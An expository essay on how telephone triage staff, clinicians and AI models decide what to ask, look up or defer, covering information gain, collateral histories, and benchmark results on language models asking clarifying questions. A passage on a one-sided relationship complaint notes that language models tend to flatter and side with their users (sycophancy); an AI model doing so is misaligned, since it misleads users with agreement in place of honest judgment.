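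Advisers who ask questions in no fixed order can miss the dangerous case. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008) arranged for trained callers to make 357 covert calls to 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres. Six of the seven cases came in pairs that differed in a single fact, which the caller revealed only if asked. The right advice was to stay at home unless that fact was present, in which case the caller needed to see someone that evening.

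| Problem | Fact that differed | Right advice without it | Right advice with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child vomiting | Head injury a few hours earlier | 96% | 2% |
| Adult with a nosebleed | New bruises | 96% | 2% |
| Adult with a fever | Irregular use of malaria tablets | 94% | 22% |

The call handlers told most callers to stay at home, so their success with the harmless cases is weak evidence of skill. They often asked people with nosebleeds about allergies or high blood pressure, which might explain the bleeding but don't affect its urgency. They didn't ask about bruises or how much blood the person had lost.

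On average, call handlers asked 21% of the questions that a panel of doctors considered obligatory. A low score didn't necessarily mean a wrong decision. The list for a vomiting child had 15 questions, and a call handler who asked only about a head injury would have scored 7% and got both cases right. Asking the right question wasn't always enough. In four of the six calls where a doctor phoned back a feverish caller who had mentioned a malaria drug, the doctor still advised staying at home.

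A script may make underestimating urgency less likely but overestimating it more likely. *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* compares 1,294 recorded calls from two Danish services. Nurses using decision-support software underestimated the urgency in 3.7% of calls, against 7.3% for general practitioners without it. However, the nurses overestimated it more often, in 9.1% of calls. Callers were not randomly assigned to nurses or doctors, so the software may not fully explain either difference.

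### Information gain and its limits

Triage scripts come from experts' judgment about which questions matter. A natural way to calculate it instead is to ask whatever will reduce uncertainty the most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which comes from the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. If the possibilities have probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, then

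$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities, and certainty is zero bits. Willis gives the example of a doctor who thinks four diagnoses are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If exertional chest pain then raises one diagnosis to 70% and lowers the others to 10% each, the entropy falls to 1.36 bits, so the finding provides 0.64 bits of information.

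Before asking, the adviser doesn't know what the answer will be and has to average over the possible answers. Expected information gain is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H - \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[H_{o}\big]$$

Here *H*<sub>o</sub> is the entropy that remains after answer *o*. The formula includes neither actions nor outcomes, so it is a poor guide to advice.

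In the headache message, suppose the pain is equally likely to be a tension headache or a migraine, and one question would settle which. The answer would provide one bit of information. But if the adviser would suggest ibuprofen for either, the answer wouldn't change the advice, so the question's value is zero.

Now suppose 2% of people who send this message would say that the pain came on suddenly. The expected gain from asking is

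$$0.02 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.02} + 0.98 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.98} \approx 0.14 \text{ bits}$$

If a question has a 2% chance of a "yes", asking it provides little information on average because the adviser can already guess the answer. A "yes" would provide 5.6 bits, but the usual "no" provides 0.03. If a "yes" leads the adviser to recommend hospital instead of a tablet, and this prevents an average loss of 90 units, the question is worth 0.02 × 90 = 1.8 units.

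| Question | Expected information gain | Value of information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it a tension headache or a migraine? | 1 bit | 0 |
| Did it come on suddenly? | 0.14 bits | 1.8 units |

An adviser who ranked questions by information gain would put the useless one first by a factor of seven.

The figure of 90 units must account for false alarms. Suppose one in ten of the people who say "yes" has a bleed in the brain, prompt treatment benefits that person by 1,000 units, and everyone who goes to hospital loses 10 units by making the trip. The average benefit is then 100 − 10 = 90. If nobody else has a bleed, the adviser shouldn't send everyone with a headache to hospital, because they would gain an average of 2 units each from treatment and lose 10 from the trip. By asking, the adviser can send only the people who say "yes", for whom the trip is worthwhile on average.

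Willis distinguishes between how informative a symptom or test is and what its consequences are. Fever in a child may alarm a parent but carries little information because many harmless illnesses cause it. A very informative test may still be too invasive or expensive to use.

Information gain is still useful because it needs only probabilities, so an adviser can calculate it without putting a number on the harm of a missed bleed. It also gives a positive value to questions that only help choose the next one. For example, asking someone with a painful arm where it hurts may not change the treatment, but it determines what to ask next. If the adviser looks only one question ahead and measures value by the effect on treatment, the value of asking is then zero. Valuing the whole sequence of questions fixes this, but the calculation quickly becomes too large to do as the number of possible questions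 grows.

### A test in which the missing facts are certain

Derkx and colleagues needed a panel to decide which questions were necessary. In August 2026 Huang and colleagues published MT-InfoSeek, a test for language models that mostly avoids the need for one by using puzzles whose rules determine which facts are necessary.

Each puzzle has variables, rules that connect them, a few values given to the model, and a target to work out. A set of hidden variables is sufficient if their values always determine the target. The size of the smallest sufficient set, *k*, measures how much information is missing. Suppose a model is told that an animal can swim, and must work out whether it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle by asking about gills, eggs and feathers. In the worst case it needs all three facts, so *k* is 3, although a "yes" to gills is enough to identify the shark.

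The researchers built most of the puzzles by hiding values in complete problems and checking that no smaller set of values would be enough to solve them. Many puzzles come in several versions with the same visible facts but different answers, so a model can't succeed by guessing the most likely answer.

| Field | Problems | What the model has to find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 3,480 | A quantity in a set of equations |
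| Biology | 800 | The state in which a network of genes settles |
| Logic | 600 | Whether a statement about someone is true |
| Medicine | 370 | A diagnosis or next step from a published decision tree |
| General knowledge | 1 | The hidden thing in a game of 20 Questions |

These 5,251 problems produce 9,006 tasks. In mathematics, logic and biology, the main score measures whether the model collected enough facts to determine the answer, regardless of the answer it then gave, so a correct guess made without those facts gets no credit.

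The models, mostly from 2025 and early 2026, were good at detecting that something was missing. In the logic problems, they answered that nothing was missing only 0.6% of the time. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. GPT-5 gave the right number in 94% of problems with one missing fact, 50% with two and 26% with three.

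Identifying which facts they needed was even harder for the models. None named the exact set in more than 40% of the problems with two missing facts, or 20% of those with three, and telling them how many facts were missing helped only modestly. Yet most models solved nearly all the logic problems once they had the missing facts, so the difficulty was in working out what to ask.

In conversation, some models stopped asking too soon and others went on too long. When three facts were missing from a logic problem, Gemini 3 Flash collected enough information in 41% of tasks. GPT-5 did so in 96%, but in 82% of tasks it kept asking after it had enough. Huang and colleagues treat every question as equally burdensome, so we can't tell from their scores whether the extra questions would be worth a real person's time. One smaller model, Qwen3-30B, could find useful questions but gave up early. When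 the researchers rejected any answer that came before the third question, it went from 28% to 53%.

A bad first question did little harm if the next one was good. In the logic problems, when a model's first question missed but its second asked for a needed fact, it collected enough information almost as often as when it started well, with a gap of at most 5 percentage points for 12 of 14 models. This comparison understates the harm of a bad first question because it leaves out conversations in which the second question missed too. Still, when three facts were missing, how long a model kept asking questions predicted its success, and whether its early questions were right no longer did.

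The medical problems also tested the order of questions. In an example on the Huang and colleagues project page, a patient has arm pain. The model's first question is where the pain is worst, and the patient answers that it is the hand. The next two questions are whether the fingers change colour in the cold (no) and whether they click or catch when they bend (yes), which points to trigger finger. If the pain had been in the forearm, the later two questions would have been wasted.

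Models that asked questions in the wrong order gave fewer correct answers, even when they eventually collected every necessary fact. The wrong order may simply be a sign that a model didn't know the right procedure, but the pattern remained when the models could consult all 59 decision trees. Perhaps the models that asked in the wrong order had also failed to follow the tree, in which case reordering their questions wouldn't have helped.

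In 20 Questions, every wrong guess is equally bad, so expected information gain is a fair measure of how good a question is. Models that asked higher-gain questions generally found the hidden thing more often. But when the researchers gave different models the same set of questions and answers, the stronger models still guessed better, so an adviser must also be able to combine the answers to benefit from good questions.

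### One question at a time or a short list

An adviser that needs three facts can ask for them one by one or all together. Huang and colleagues found that in logic and biology, models often did better when they spread the same number of questions over several turns, probably because each question could build on the last answer.

The mathematics problems were an exception. When limited to one question per turn, several models stopped too early and guessed. When four quantities were missing from one of the simpler problems, gpt-oss-120B on its medium setting took only 2.4 turns on average and collected enough information in 60% of cases. GPT-5-mini asked all four questions almost every time. The quantities were mostly independent, so models had little to gain from waiting for one answer before asking the next question.

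These tests don't count extra turns against the assistant, but a person who gets three questions one at a time has to read and answer three messages before getting any advice, and may leave after the first. If the questions come in a list, they can answer all three in one reply. So whether to ask one at a time depends on how likely an answer is to change the next question or make it unnecessary.

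When an adviser asks about danger signs one at a time, an early answer is very unlikely to make the later questions unnecessary. Suppose there are three signs, each with an independent 2% chance of a "yes". If the adviser stops at the first "yes", 96% of people will still get to the third question, so asking separately adds two exchanges for nearly everyone. The adviser can instead put all three in one message: "Did the pain come on suddenly, have you hit your head recently, or do you have a fever with a stiff neck?" If any "yes" means going to hospital, the adviser doesn't need to know which sign the person has.

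Other questions depend on earlier answers. The strength of the tablets matters only if the person has already taken some today, so the adviser should first ask whether they have. For the headache, the adviser could reasonably ask about the danger signs in one message and send a second only if the reply calls for it. The list of signs has to be short, since someone who reads ten items may reply only to the last one.

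### Questions people can answer

A question is easy to answer when it is about something the person can see, do or remember. Telephone protocols need such questions because the adviser can't examine anyone. The obligatory questions in Derkx and colleagues include whether a feverish child can touch their forehead to their knees, which checks for a stiff neck, and when the child last passed urine, which helps show whether they are dehydrated. A parent can answer both without medical knowledge. The Tokyo nurses check the airway by asking "Can you speak normally?"

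A question also works better when its words have only one reasonable meaning. In the 20 Questions games, the models that played the answerer gave different answers about whether a Christmas tree is a living thing. One answered no, and the other two answered that it was unclear. "Is your headache severe?" is ambiguous too, because people use "severe" for very different amounts of pain. "Did it reach its worst almost at once, or did it build up?" gives the person two descriptions to choose from.

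Naming a specific event can also remind people of something they had forgotten. In the Dutch study, the caller with the vomiting child had instructions to mention a head injury only if asked. The caller was then to thank the call handler for the reminder and explain that the boy had fallen while playing that afternoon and had a swelling on the back of his head.

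## When to look beyond the person's own account

The caller with the vomiting child knew about the fall and only needed reminding. But even a well-worded question can't uncover some facts, because the person has forgotten them, never knew them or would rather not say. The adviser then needs a collateral source, such as a relative, an old record or a blood test. Consulting one takes time and can intrude on the person's privacy, so clinicians have to decide when it is worth it.

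### Facts the person can't supply

Suppose an 84-year-old arrives in hospital confused. If the confusion began in the past few days, it is probably delirium, a sudden, treatable disturbance that often comes with an acute illness. If it has been growing for three years, dementia is more likely. The patient may look much the same either way and be unable to describe what they were like last month. In *The collateral history*, Fitzpatrick, Doyle and colleagues (2020) argue that doctors can't assess such a patient adequately without asking someone else how the confusion developed.

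One question to a relative may be enough to detect dementia in a hospital patient. Hendry, Quinn and colleagues tested one that asks how the patient's memory has changed over the past five years, "up to just before their current illness". Without that last phrase, the relative might describe delirium instead.

Patients with psychiatric problems can also be unreliable about their own past. *Resemblance of Symptoms for Major Depression Assessed at Interview* notes that people remember past illness imprecisely, and that their present mood affects whether they recall an earlier depression. Medical records avoid this problem because clinicians usually write them at the time, but the records contain only what somebody thought worth writing down.

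A diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in an adult requires several symptoms to have been present in childhood, a period the patient may barely remember. No scan or laboratory test is accurate enough to replace the history. Adamou, Arif and colleagues (2024), in *The adult ADHD assessment quality assurance standard*, recommend hearing from someone who knew the patient as a child, usually a parent or older sibling, and from someone who knows them well now. These are often different people, and getting both to an appointment is difficult, so the patient can bring written summaries from them instead. School reports can also help.

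The standard classes informants as "highly recommended" rather than essential, so a 60-year-old whose parents are dead can still be assessed. If information is missing or contradictory, the clinician should consider whether the diagnosis is still justified and discuss the problem in the report. These recommendations are the consensus of nine British specialists, who didn't measure how often an informant changes the diagnosis.

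One informant may not see enough of the patient's life. *Taking a collateral history* points out that patients can behave differently in different settings. An ADHD diagnosis requires problems in at least two areas of life, but a partner who sees the patient only at home can't say much about work.

Medicine lists are a more everyday problem. Doctors and medical students interviewed for *Medical students' and doctors' attitudes towards older patients and their care* said that patients forget what they take and relatives don't always know. The family doctor or care home may have the list but be hard to reach at night. One participant described a patient whose medicines nobody could confirm for a few days, so staff had to guess, which is dangerous for someone who depends on insulin.

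### Facts the person may hide

In *Clinician Perspectives on Using Computational Mental Health Insights*, Yoo, Ernala and colleagues (2021) mention two reasons besides poor memory why mental health clinicians look for collateral information. Patients want to make a good impression and tend to give socially acceptable answers, and they sometimes have something to lose by being honest.

An incomplete account is a particular concern when clinicians assess the risk of violence in people with a first episode of psychosis (their first period of symptoms such as delusions or hallucinations). Most people with psychosis are never violent, but about one in ten commit violence after first contact with services. Whiting, Glogowska and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 clinicians and 12 patients and carers from two English services for *Approaches and challenges to assessing risk of violence in first episode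 psychosis*. The clinicians doubted that patients would always volunteer past offences, and some had learned of a conviction only after looking after the patient for some time. One patient said they might have kept quiet while in hospital because they expected honesty to bring more restrictions.

Better questions wouldn't remove that incentive. Police records would avoid the problem, but the clinicians weren't sure how worried they had to be before requesting them, or how to request them. They usually asked a few screening questions and looked further only if something caused concern. That makes sense given the testing threshold, since checking everyone would mostly find nothing and might damage patients' trust in the service. But a patient who hides a conviction may also give reassuring answers to the screening questions.

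Patients and carers thought it reasonable for clinicians to contact the police when there was cause. But the researchers had trouble recruiting patients who had been in contact with the justice system, who are the most affected and might disagree.

A person at risk of suicide may similarly say little to avoid being admitted. The stakes alone can justify phoning a relative. *The Nature of Help-Seeking During Psychiatric Emergency Service Visits* cites older studies in which only 22% to 43% of psychiatric emergency patients arrived with somebody, so the clinician will often have to find an informant. In *Suicide risk, personality disorder and hospital admission after assessment*, emergency clinicians recorded how involved the family was and whether it had asked for the patient's admission. Such a request may mean that the family has seen something alarming or is exhausted, so the clinician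 should ask what prompted it.

### What clinicians consult in practice

In *Measuring and Quantifying Collateral Information in Psychiatry* (2021), Owoyemi, Salcone and colleagues asked seven clinicians at McLean Hospital in Massachusetts to fill in a checklist after follow-up appointments with 89 patients.

| Source | Share of appointments |
| --- | --- |
| Medical records | 70% |
| Another mental health professional | 30% |
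| Laboratory results | 24% |
| Family or caregiver | 22% |
| Questionnaires the patient filled in | 11% |
| The patient's school | 6% |
| The patient's digital information | 2% |
| Nothing | 12% |

Clinicians consulted records three times as often as relatives, probably because a record is already on the screen and nobody has to give permission or answer the phone. The figures would presumably be higher for first appointments, when the clinician knows less. They also varied widely between clinicians. One consulted an average of 0.25 sources per patient, while the only clinician from a child and adolescent clinic consulted four for every patient.

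Doctors can fail to question relatives even when the patient's own account is inadequate. Fitzpatrick and colleagues checked the notes of 100 patients aged 75 or over in an Irish hospital. Of the 43 with signs of cognitive impairment, only 19 had a collateral history, which is an account from someone who knows the patient. Only about half of those histories described the patient's thinking before the illness, the fact a doctor most needs to tell delirium from dementia. The researchers acknowledge that some patients with mild impairment may not have needed a collateral history.

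### How often it changes the decision

The best evidence comes from *Methods to improve diagnostic accuracy in a community mental health setting* (2000), a study of 200 psychiatric outpatients in the United States who already had diagnoses from routine care. The researchers gave each patient a structured interview, which covers a fixed set of symptoms. A nurse then read the patient's medical records and corrected the diagnosis where necessary. Finally, a psychiatrist or psychologist reviewed everything, interviewed the patient again and settled on a reference diagnosis.

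| Method | Agreement with the reference (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Diagnoses that differed | Differences that could seriously affect care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine care | 0.45 | 94 | 64 |
| Structured interview | 0.61 | 65 | 51 |
| Structured interview and records | 0.76 | 43 | 30 |

The last column counts differences that would imply another treatment, another prognosis or further medical tests. Reading the records reduced these from 51 to 30, so it made an important difference for roughly one patient in ten. Asking better questions in the structured interview had already reduced wrong diagnoses by slightly more than the records did, although it prevented fewer of the serious ones.

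These figures probably overstate the value of the records. The person who made the reference diagnosis had seen the nurse's corrections, which accounts for some of the agreement. All the patients also had severe mental illness and a history of treatment, so their records contained a lot of information. Records would add less for someone who has rarely seen a doctor.

At McLean, clinicians who consulted any source learned something about the patient's current condition in 78% of appointments, but they may not have changed the plan as a result. Owoyemi and colleagues found that clinicians who consulted more sources also took more actions afterwards, such as adjusting medication, and the association remained after the researchers allowed for differences between clinicians. This could be because sicker patients give clinicians more reasons both to consult sources and to act.

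A source is also no help if nobody uses it. Titlestad, Haugarvoll and colleagues (2024) report in *Delirium is frequently underdiagnosed among older hospitalised patients* that doctors often miss delirium even though the information is in the hospital's own records.

### Consent and confidentiality

Confidentiality restricts what a clinician may tell a patient's relatives, but it doesn't stop the clinician from listening to them. If a mother phones to say that her son has stopped sleeping and bought a knife, the clinician can hear her out without telling her anything about his diagnosis or treatment. Clinicians sometimes treat listening as if it were disclosure, and so miss information they were free to receive. All the carers in the study by Whiting and colleagues had at some point felt poorly informed because of confidentiality, and they wanted clinicians to use what the carers knew.

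A clinician who phones a relative reveals that the person is a patient, which taking a relative's call need not do, so the clinician should normally ask the patient first. Some will refuse. In *Evaluation of patient-centered rehabilitation model targeting older persons with a hip fracture*, 14 of 163 eligible patients declined to take part because they didn't want to involve an informant. That was research on rehabilitation, and refusals may be more common when the subject is more sensitive, such as drinking or a past conviction.

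Patients and carers told Whiting and colleagues that relatives need a way to raise concerns privately, especially about violence at home. If a relative reports an assault and the clinician then asks the patient about it, the patient will know who reported it. The clinician has to find another way to raise the subject, such as routine questions about arguments at home, or agree with the relative how to use the information. Interviewing the patient and a relative together is more efficient, but Adamou and colleagues recommend it only if the patient consents and doesn't feel inhibited.

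### When accounts conflict

Relatives may be frightened or worn out, or have interests of their own, such as wanting the house. They can also be honestly wrong. In one American case, a hospital admitted a man with autism against his will, partly because of misleading information from his foster mother. He told staff that he wasn't hallucinating but was "imaginative because I have autism". The admitting psychiatrist thought him an unreliable witness, partly because of the autism, but the man's account turned out to be correct. *The effect of collateral information on involuntary psychiatric commitment* (2019), which describes the case, recommends treating the patient's story as true until something disproves it.

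Fitzpatrick and colleagues agree that a relative's account should never outweigh the patient's, because caregivers don't always have the patient's interests at heart. This is a sensible way to protect vulnerable people, but it can't be right for every fact. A daughter may know better than her confused father whether he fell on Sunday, though he is still the authority on whether he is in pain and where he wants to live.

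For a plain matter of fact, the adviser should consider how likely each person would be to say what they said if it were true, and if it were false. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the father fell, which is odds of 0.25. His memory is poor, so he would mention only 40% of falls, and he would report a fall that never happened 2% of the time. His daughter lives with him and would report 85% of his falls, with a false report 5% of the time. He says he didn't fall and she says he did. If their errors are independent, the odds become

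$$0.25 \times \frac{0.60}{0.98} \times \frac{0.85}{0.05} \approx 2.6$$

which is a probability of 72%. The same two answers can lead to very different conclusions:

| Father | Daughter | Chance that he fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor memory | Reports a false fall 5% of the time | 72% |
| Poor memory | Wants him in a care home, and reports a false fall 50% of the time | 21% |
| Good memory (mentions 95% of falls) | Reports a false fall 5% of the time | 18% |

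The adviser can rarely put numbers on these things, but can ask the daughter how she knows. Her report is strong evidence if she saw him on the floor, but it adds little if she heard about it from her brother, who has been arguing for the care home. If even an 18% chance of a fall justifies a head scan, the doctor should order one without trying to resolve the conflict.

### What an assistant can look up

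Besides searching the web and opening files, some AI assistants can remember earlier chats or consult a connected health record. An assistant can't phone a patient's relatives, but the user can ask a relative a question and report the answer, or share a letter from a specialist.

A reasonable rule is for the assistant to look up what it can and ask for what only the person knows. Asking people for facts already in a file they uploaded wastes their time. If the assistant searches for what they meant or how they feel, it wastes its own time and tends to end up guessing.

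| What the assistant needs to know | Where to find it |
| --- | --- |
| Whether ibuprofen interacts with a prescribed drug | A reliable medical website |
| Which drugs a doctor has prescribed | The health record, if the user has connected one |
| Whether the user is still taking them | The user |
| How the headache began | The user |
| What the scan last year found | The report, which the user may be able to upload |

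The second and third rows are easy to confuse. A record lists what a doctor prescribed, but people stop taking some medicines and buy others without a prescription. The assistant can use the record to ask a better question, such as "Your record lists warfarin, a blood thinner. Are you still taking it?" The assistant also has to check that the record belongs to the person the question is about. If a user asks whether their mother can take ibuprofen, the user's kidney results are irrelevant.

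Using old chats requires more caution. Yoo and colleagues built a tool that summarised patients' Facebook activity for mental health clinicians, and tested it in interviews with 15 clinicians. To measure insomnia, for example, the tool counted posts between midnight and 5 a.m., so a night-shift nurse who posts during her break would look like an insomniac. The clinicians thought the tool could help them talk with patients, but they doubted that posts always reflected real behaviour and worried that patients would feel monitored.

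Memory of past conversations has the same weaknesses. If a user mentioned in March that they were trying for a baby, the assistant has good reason to ask about pregnancy before recommending ibuprofen in June. It shouldn't assume they are pregnant, and it should word the question so that it doesn't hurt someone who has miscarried or struggled to conceive. "Is there any chance you're pregnant?" is a routine question in any pharmacy and doesn't require mentioning the earlier chat.

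Looking something up can burden the person more than asking them. Searching a public website does little more than delay them a few seconds, but reading through their messages to find something they could have told the assistant in one word intrudes on them more than a question would.

### When more searching can't help

Sometimes the assistant discovers what information is missing only after it starts searching. A search may turn up three people with the same name, or two editions of a report with different figures. *InteractComp* (October 2025) noted that commercial search agents asked for clarification only once, before the search began. If they found an ambiguity later, they confidently chose one interpretation.

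*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this called DiscoBench, with 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that an agent can answer only by a chain of web searches. The researchers made 463 of the steps ambiguous, often by replacing a detail that identified one thing with a description that fitted several, such as an author and a decade instead of a book's title. In other cases they left out the date or the standard for a ranking, or inserted a factual mistake. At each step the agent could search, answer, or question a simulated user, a language model given the missing clue.

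The best of 11 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 40.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 39.8%. The five models that also tried clear versions of the questions did 27 to 40 percentage points better on them, so ambiguity was a large part of the difficulty. The questions contained an average of 2.2 ambiguities each, but no model asked more than 0.84 clarifying questions on average. The gap between those averages may overstate how many chances to ask the models missed, because a model that went wrong early may never have reached the later ambiguities.

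The researchers also compared what the agents did at 146 of the ambiguous steps:

| What the agent did | Average success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Guessed without much searching | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |

Extra searching didn't help because the web doesn't contain what the user had in mind. Tao and colleagues think an agent that keeps searching has often already noticed several candidates but doesn't ask the user. They emphasise that these agents did even worse than those that guessed straight away. The difference is small, and agents may have searched longest at the hardest steps, so it isn't good evidence that searching does harm.

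The advantage of asking is much larger, but the design of the test guarantees some of it. The researchers checked that a single clue would resolve each ambiguity, and the simulated user always had that clue. Real people may have forgotten which edition they saw, or may not know that there were two.

The agents were generally better at spotting factual mistakes in the question, which conflict with what a search finds, than at spotting descriptions that fit several things. When a description fits several things, the first result looks fine, so the agent has no reason to stop unless it checks whether anything else fits too.

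The models also differed in how often and how well they asked. Qwen3.6-Max asked only about 15 questions in the whole test, but nearly 90% of them got it to the next step. MiniMax-M2.7 asked far more often, but only 61% of its questions did so. Reminding the models that a question might be ambiguous made them better at noticing ambiguities, but raised average accuracy only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

An assistant that can ask questions still needs to search. Without the search tool, Doubao's accuracy fell from 43.1% to 2.4%. By searching first, the assistant can also learn what to ask. Someone who thinks there is only one report will find it hard to answer "Which report do you mean?" but can quickly answer "Do you mean the March edition or the revised one from July?" An assistant should stop searching when several candidates fit everything the person has said and only the person can choose between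 them. Text it has already retrieved can make this harder, because models tend to ask less when they have a plausible document.

### A quarrel with one side missing

An assistant can't learn some facts by searching or by asking the user. Suppose a user writes, "My partner shouted at me in front of our friends because I was late for dinner. Why are they so controlling, and should I leave?" The partner could explain the shouting, but isn't in the conversation. Like the foster mother in the psychiatric case, the user is describing someone else's behaviour, was involved in what happened, and has an interest in how it sounds.

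An assistant can easily side with the person telling the story. Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Even a model without this tendency would favor the user if it took the account at face value, because the user chose which facts to include. They may have left out that this was the fifth time they were late, or that the dinner was for the partner's birthday. People leave such things out without meaning to deceive anyone, because their own reasons are more vivid to them than their partner's. The assistant can check for this bias by rewriting the message as the partner might have written it: "My partner turned up an hour late to my birthday dinner again and I lost my temper." If it sided with the user but would also side with the partner after reading this version, its judgment depends on who wrote the message.

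Doubting the user's account can also do harm. Some people who describe a controlling partner are describing abuse, and an assistant that answers "there are two sides to every story" may persuade them to stay silent. The assistant should therefore start with the question whose answer would most change its advice: "Have you ever felt afraid of your partner, or have they hurt or threatened you?" If the user says yes, the assistant should focus on their safety and where they can get help. It shouldn't suggest asking for the partner's side, because confronting a violent partner can be dangerous.

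If the answer is no, a few other questions are useful. "Has this happened before?" helps distinguish a bad evening from a pattern. "What would your partner say happened?" can bring out facts the user left out, though the answer is only the user's guess at the partner's view. "What were you hoping to do next?" matters because someone who wants to get through the weekend calmly needs different advice from someone who has been thinking of leaving for a year.

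The user can also paste in the messages from that evening, ask a friend who was at the table, or ask the partner directly when things are calm. Each source can still be one-sided, since the user chooses which messages to paste and probably which friend to ask. Messages also contain things the partner wrote in private, so the assistant shouldn't ask for a whole chat history when the user's summary would do.

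Much of the advice doesn't depend on who was right. The assistant can say that being shouted at in front of friends is humiliating, and help the user raise it without starting another fight, perhaps by saying "I was embarrassed when you shouted at me" and then asking what had made their partner so angry. That works whether the partner is often harsh or had waited an hour for the user at their own birthday dinner, and the partner's reply will give the user information the assistant could not have found.

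The assistant doesn't have to decide whether the partner is "controlling". It has only one person's account of one evening, and psychiatrists are reluctant to diagnose people they haven't examined even when they know much more than that. It can still tell the user which behaviours would be warning signs, such as checking the user's phone, restricting their money or cutting them off from friends. The user can compare these with what they have seen of their partner over months or years.

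## When to hold back a judgment, and what to say meanwhile

An assistant that won't yet call the partner "controlling" is deferring judgment. Deferring makes sense only if asking another question wouldn't do better. That can happen because the fact that would settle the matter doesn't exist yet, because the person can't supply it, or because the assistant isn't competent to use it.

Clinicians have several ways of deferring, and each suits a different obstacle:

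| Way of deferring | What the clinician does | Why asking now wouldn't settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watchful waiting | Leaves the problem untreated for a set time | Nobody knows yet whether it will clear up |
| Provisional diagnosis | Acts on the likeliest explanation and stays ready to change it | The telling symptoms may not have appeared |
| Delayed prescription | Prescribes a drug to take only if the patient doesn't improve | Nobody knows yet whether the patient will need it |
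| Referral | Passes the case to someone with other skills or equipment | The clinician can't get the fact, or can't interpret it |
| Declining to judge | Gives no opinion on someone they haven't examined | The person who has the facts isn't there |

### Letting time pass

More questions about a two-day-old sore throat won't reveal whether it will be better on day five. Doctors use the term "test of time" for waiting to find out. Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues (2022) write in *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up* that this is a large part of general practice, where most consultations end without a definite diagnosis. They warn that waiting can harm patients who don't know what to look out for.

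A provisional diagnosis lets treatment begin, but patients may not realise that it is provisional. Edwards, Ridd and colleagues (2019), in *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations*, analysed recordings of 318 British consultations covering 555 problems. The doctors expressed uncertainty about the diagnosis for 46% of the problems, though some of the other diagnoses will have been certain. They gave the likely duration of only 23% of the problems, and a patient who doesn't know how long an illness should last can't tell when it has gone on too long.

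The wording matters too. Friedemann Smith and colleagues found some evidence that parents react better to a doctor who names the most likely causes than to one who just admits uncertainty.

Delayed prescriptions have the advantage that researchers have tested them in randomised trials. In one British trial, patients could fill their prescription if their sore throat hadn't started to settle after three days. In others, patients had to collect the prescription from reception or contact the practice again. *Delayed antibiotic prescribing for respiratory tract infections* (Stuart, Hounkpatin and colleagues, 2021) combined the records of 55,682 patients from nine trials and four observational studies. Some of the studies used watchful waiting instead of a prescription.

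Two to four days after the consultation, symptoms were about equally severe whether patients had received delayed antibiotics, immediate antibiotics or none, differing by 0.02 points or less on a scale from 0 to 6. Illness lasted 11.4 days with delayed antibiotics and 10.9 with immediate ones. Hospital admissions and deaths were somewhat less common with delayed antibiotics than with the other two, but this could be due to chance. Children under five did slightly worse with delayed than with immediate antibiotics, by 0.1 points.

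More than nine in ten of these patients came from the observational studies, in which doctors chose who should wait. The doctors may have chosen the patients most likely to recover, and the researchers could adjust only for recorded differences. An earlier review of ten trials also found that in some of them, delay was worse for fever and pain.

For an adviser who can't prescribe anything, the comparison with no antibiotics is more useful. Symptoms were no different, but patients with a delayed prescription had 28% lower odds of coming back with the same or a worse illness and were slightly more satisfied. Perhaps it helped that they knew what to do if they didn't get better and already had the means to do it.

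### Leaving the judgment to someone else

If the person with the headache mentions that one arm has gone weak, the assistant should refer them immediately. Questions about the arm can't rule out a stroke, because that takes an examination and probably a scan, and every further question delays the scan. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a test of whether AI models recognise patients who need urgent attention, treats weakness in a limb or the face together with a headache as a possible stroke or bleed.

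Since 1973, the American Psychiatric Association's code of ethics has barred psychiatrists from giving a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined the person and have authorisation to speak. This is called the Goldwater rule, after Barry Goldwater, a 1964 US presidential candidate whose mental fitness psychiatrists had judged in a magazine survey. Psychiatrists may still explain psychiatric matters in general.

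The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Remains Committed to Supporting Goldwater Rule* gives three reasons for the rule. A psychiatric evaluation requires consent, a sound opinion requires the patient's history and a first-hand examination, and speculation about public figures can stigmatise people with mental illness.

Critics reply that the rule silences people who may have something important to say. *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule* (2016) raises the right to speak one's conscience about the psychological stability of people in high office. If a leader controls nuclear weapons, even a modest chance of a dangerous disorder might justify a warning. The claim about examinations is also open to doubt, because a politician's decades of speeches and decisions may reveal more than an hour's interview. But an interview can uncover things the public never sees, such as a medical illness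 or a drug's side effects. Psychiatrists who dislike a politician may also see a disorder too readily.

The objections about consent and stigma are weaker in the quarrel over dinner because the user is asking in private, but the objection about method fully applies.

### Turning a deferral into advice

A person who hears only "let's wait and see" has to work out alone how long to wait and what would count as getting worse. Safety-netting fills this gap by telling them what to watch for, by when to act and where to go. The British doctor Roger Neighbour introduced the term in 1987, with three questions for doctors to ask themselves when they make a preliminary diagnosis. They work equally well for the headache:

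| Neighbour's question | Answer for the headache |
| --- | --- |
| If I'm right, what do I expect to happen? | It fades over the next few days |
| How will I know if I'm wrong? | It gets worse, doesn't go away, or a danger sign appears |
| What would I do then? | See a doctor, or go to hospital for a danger sign |

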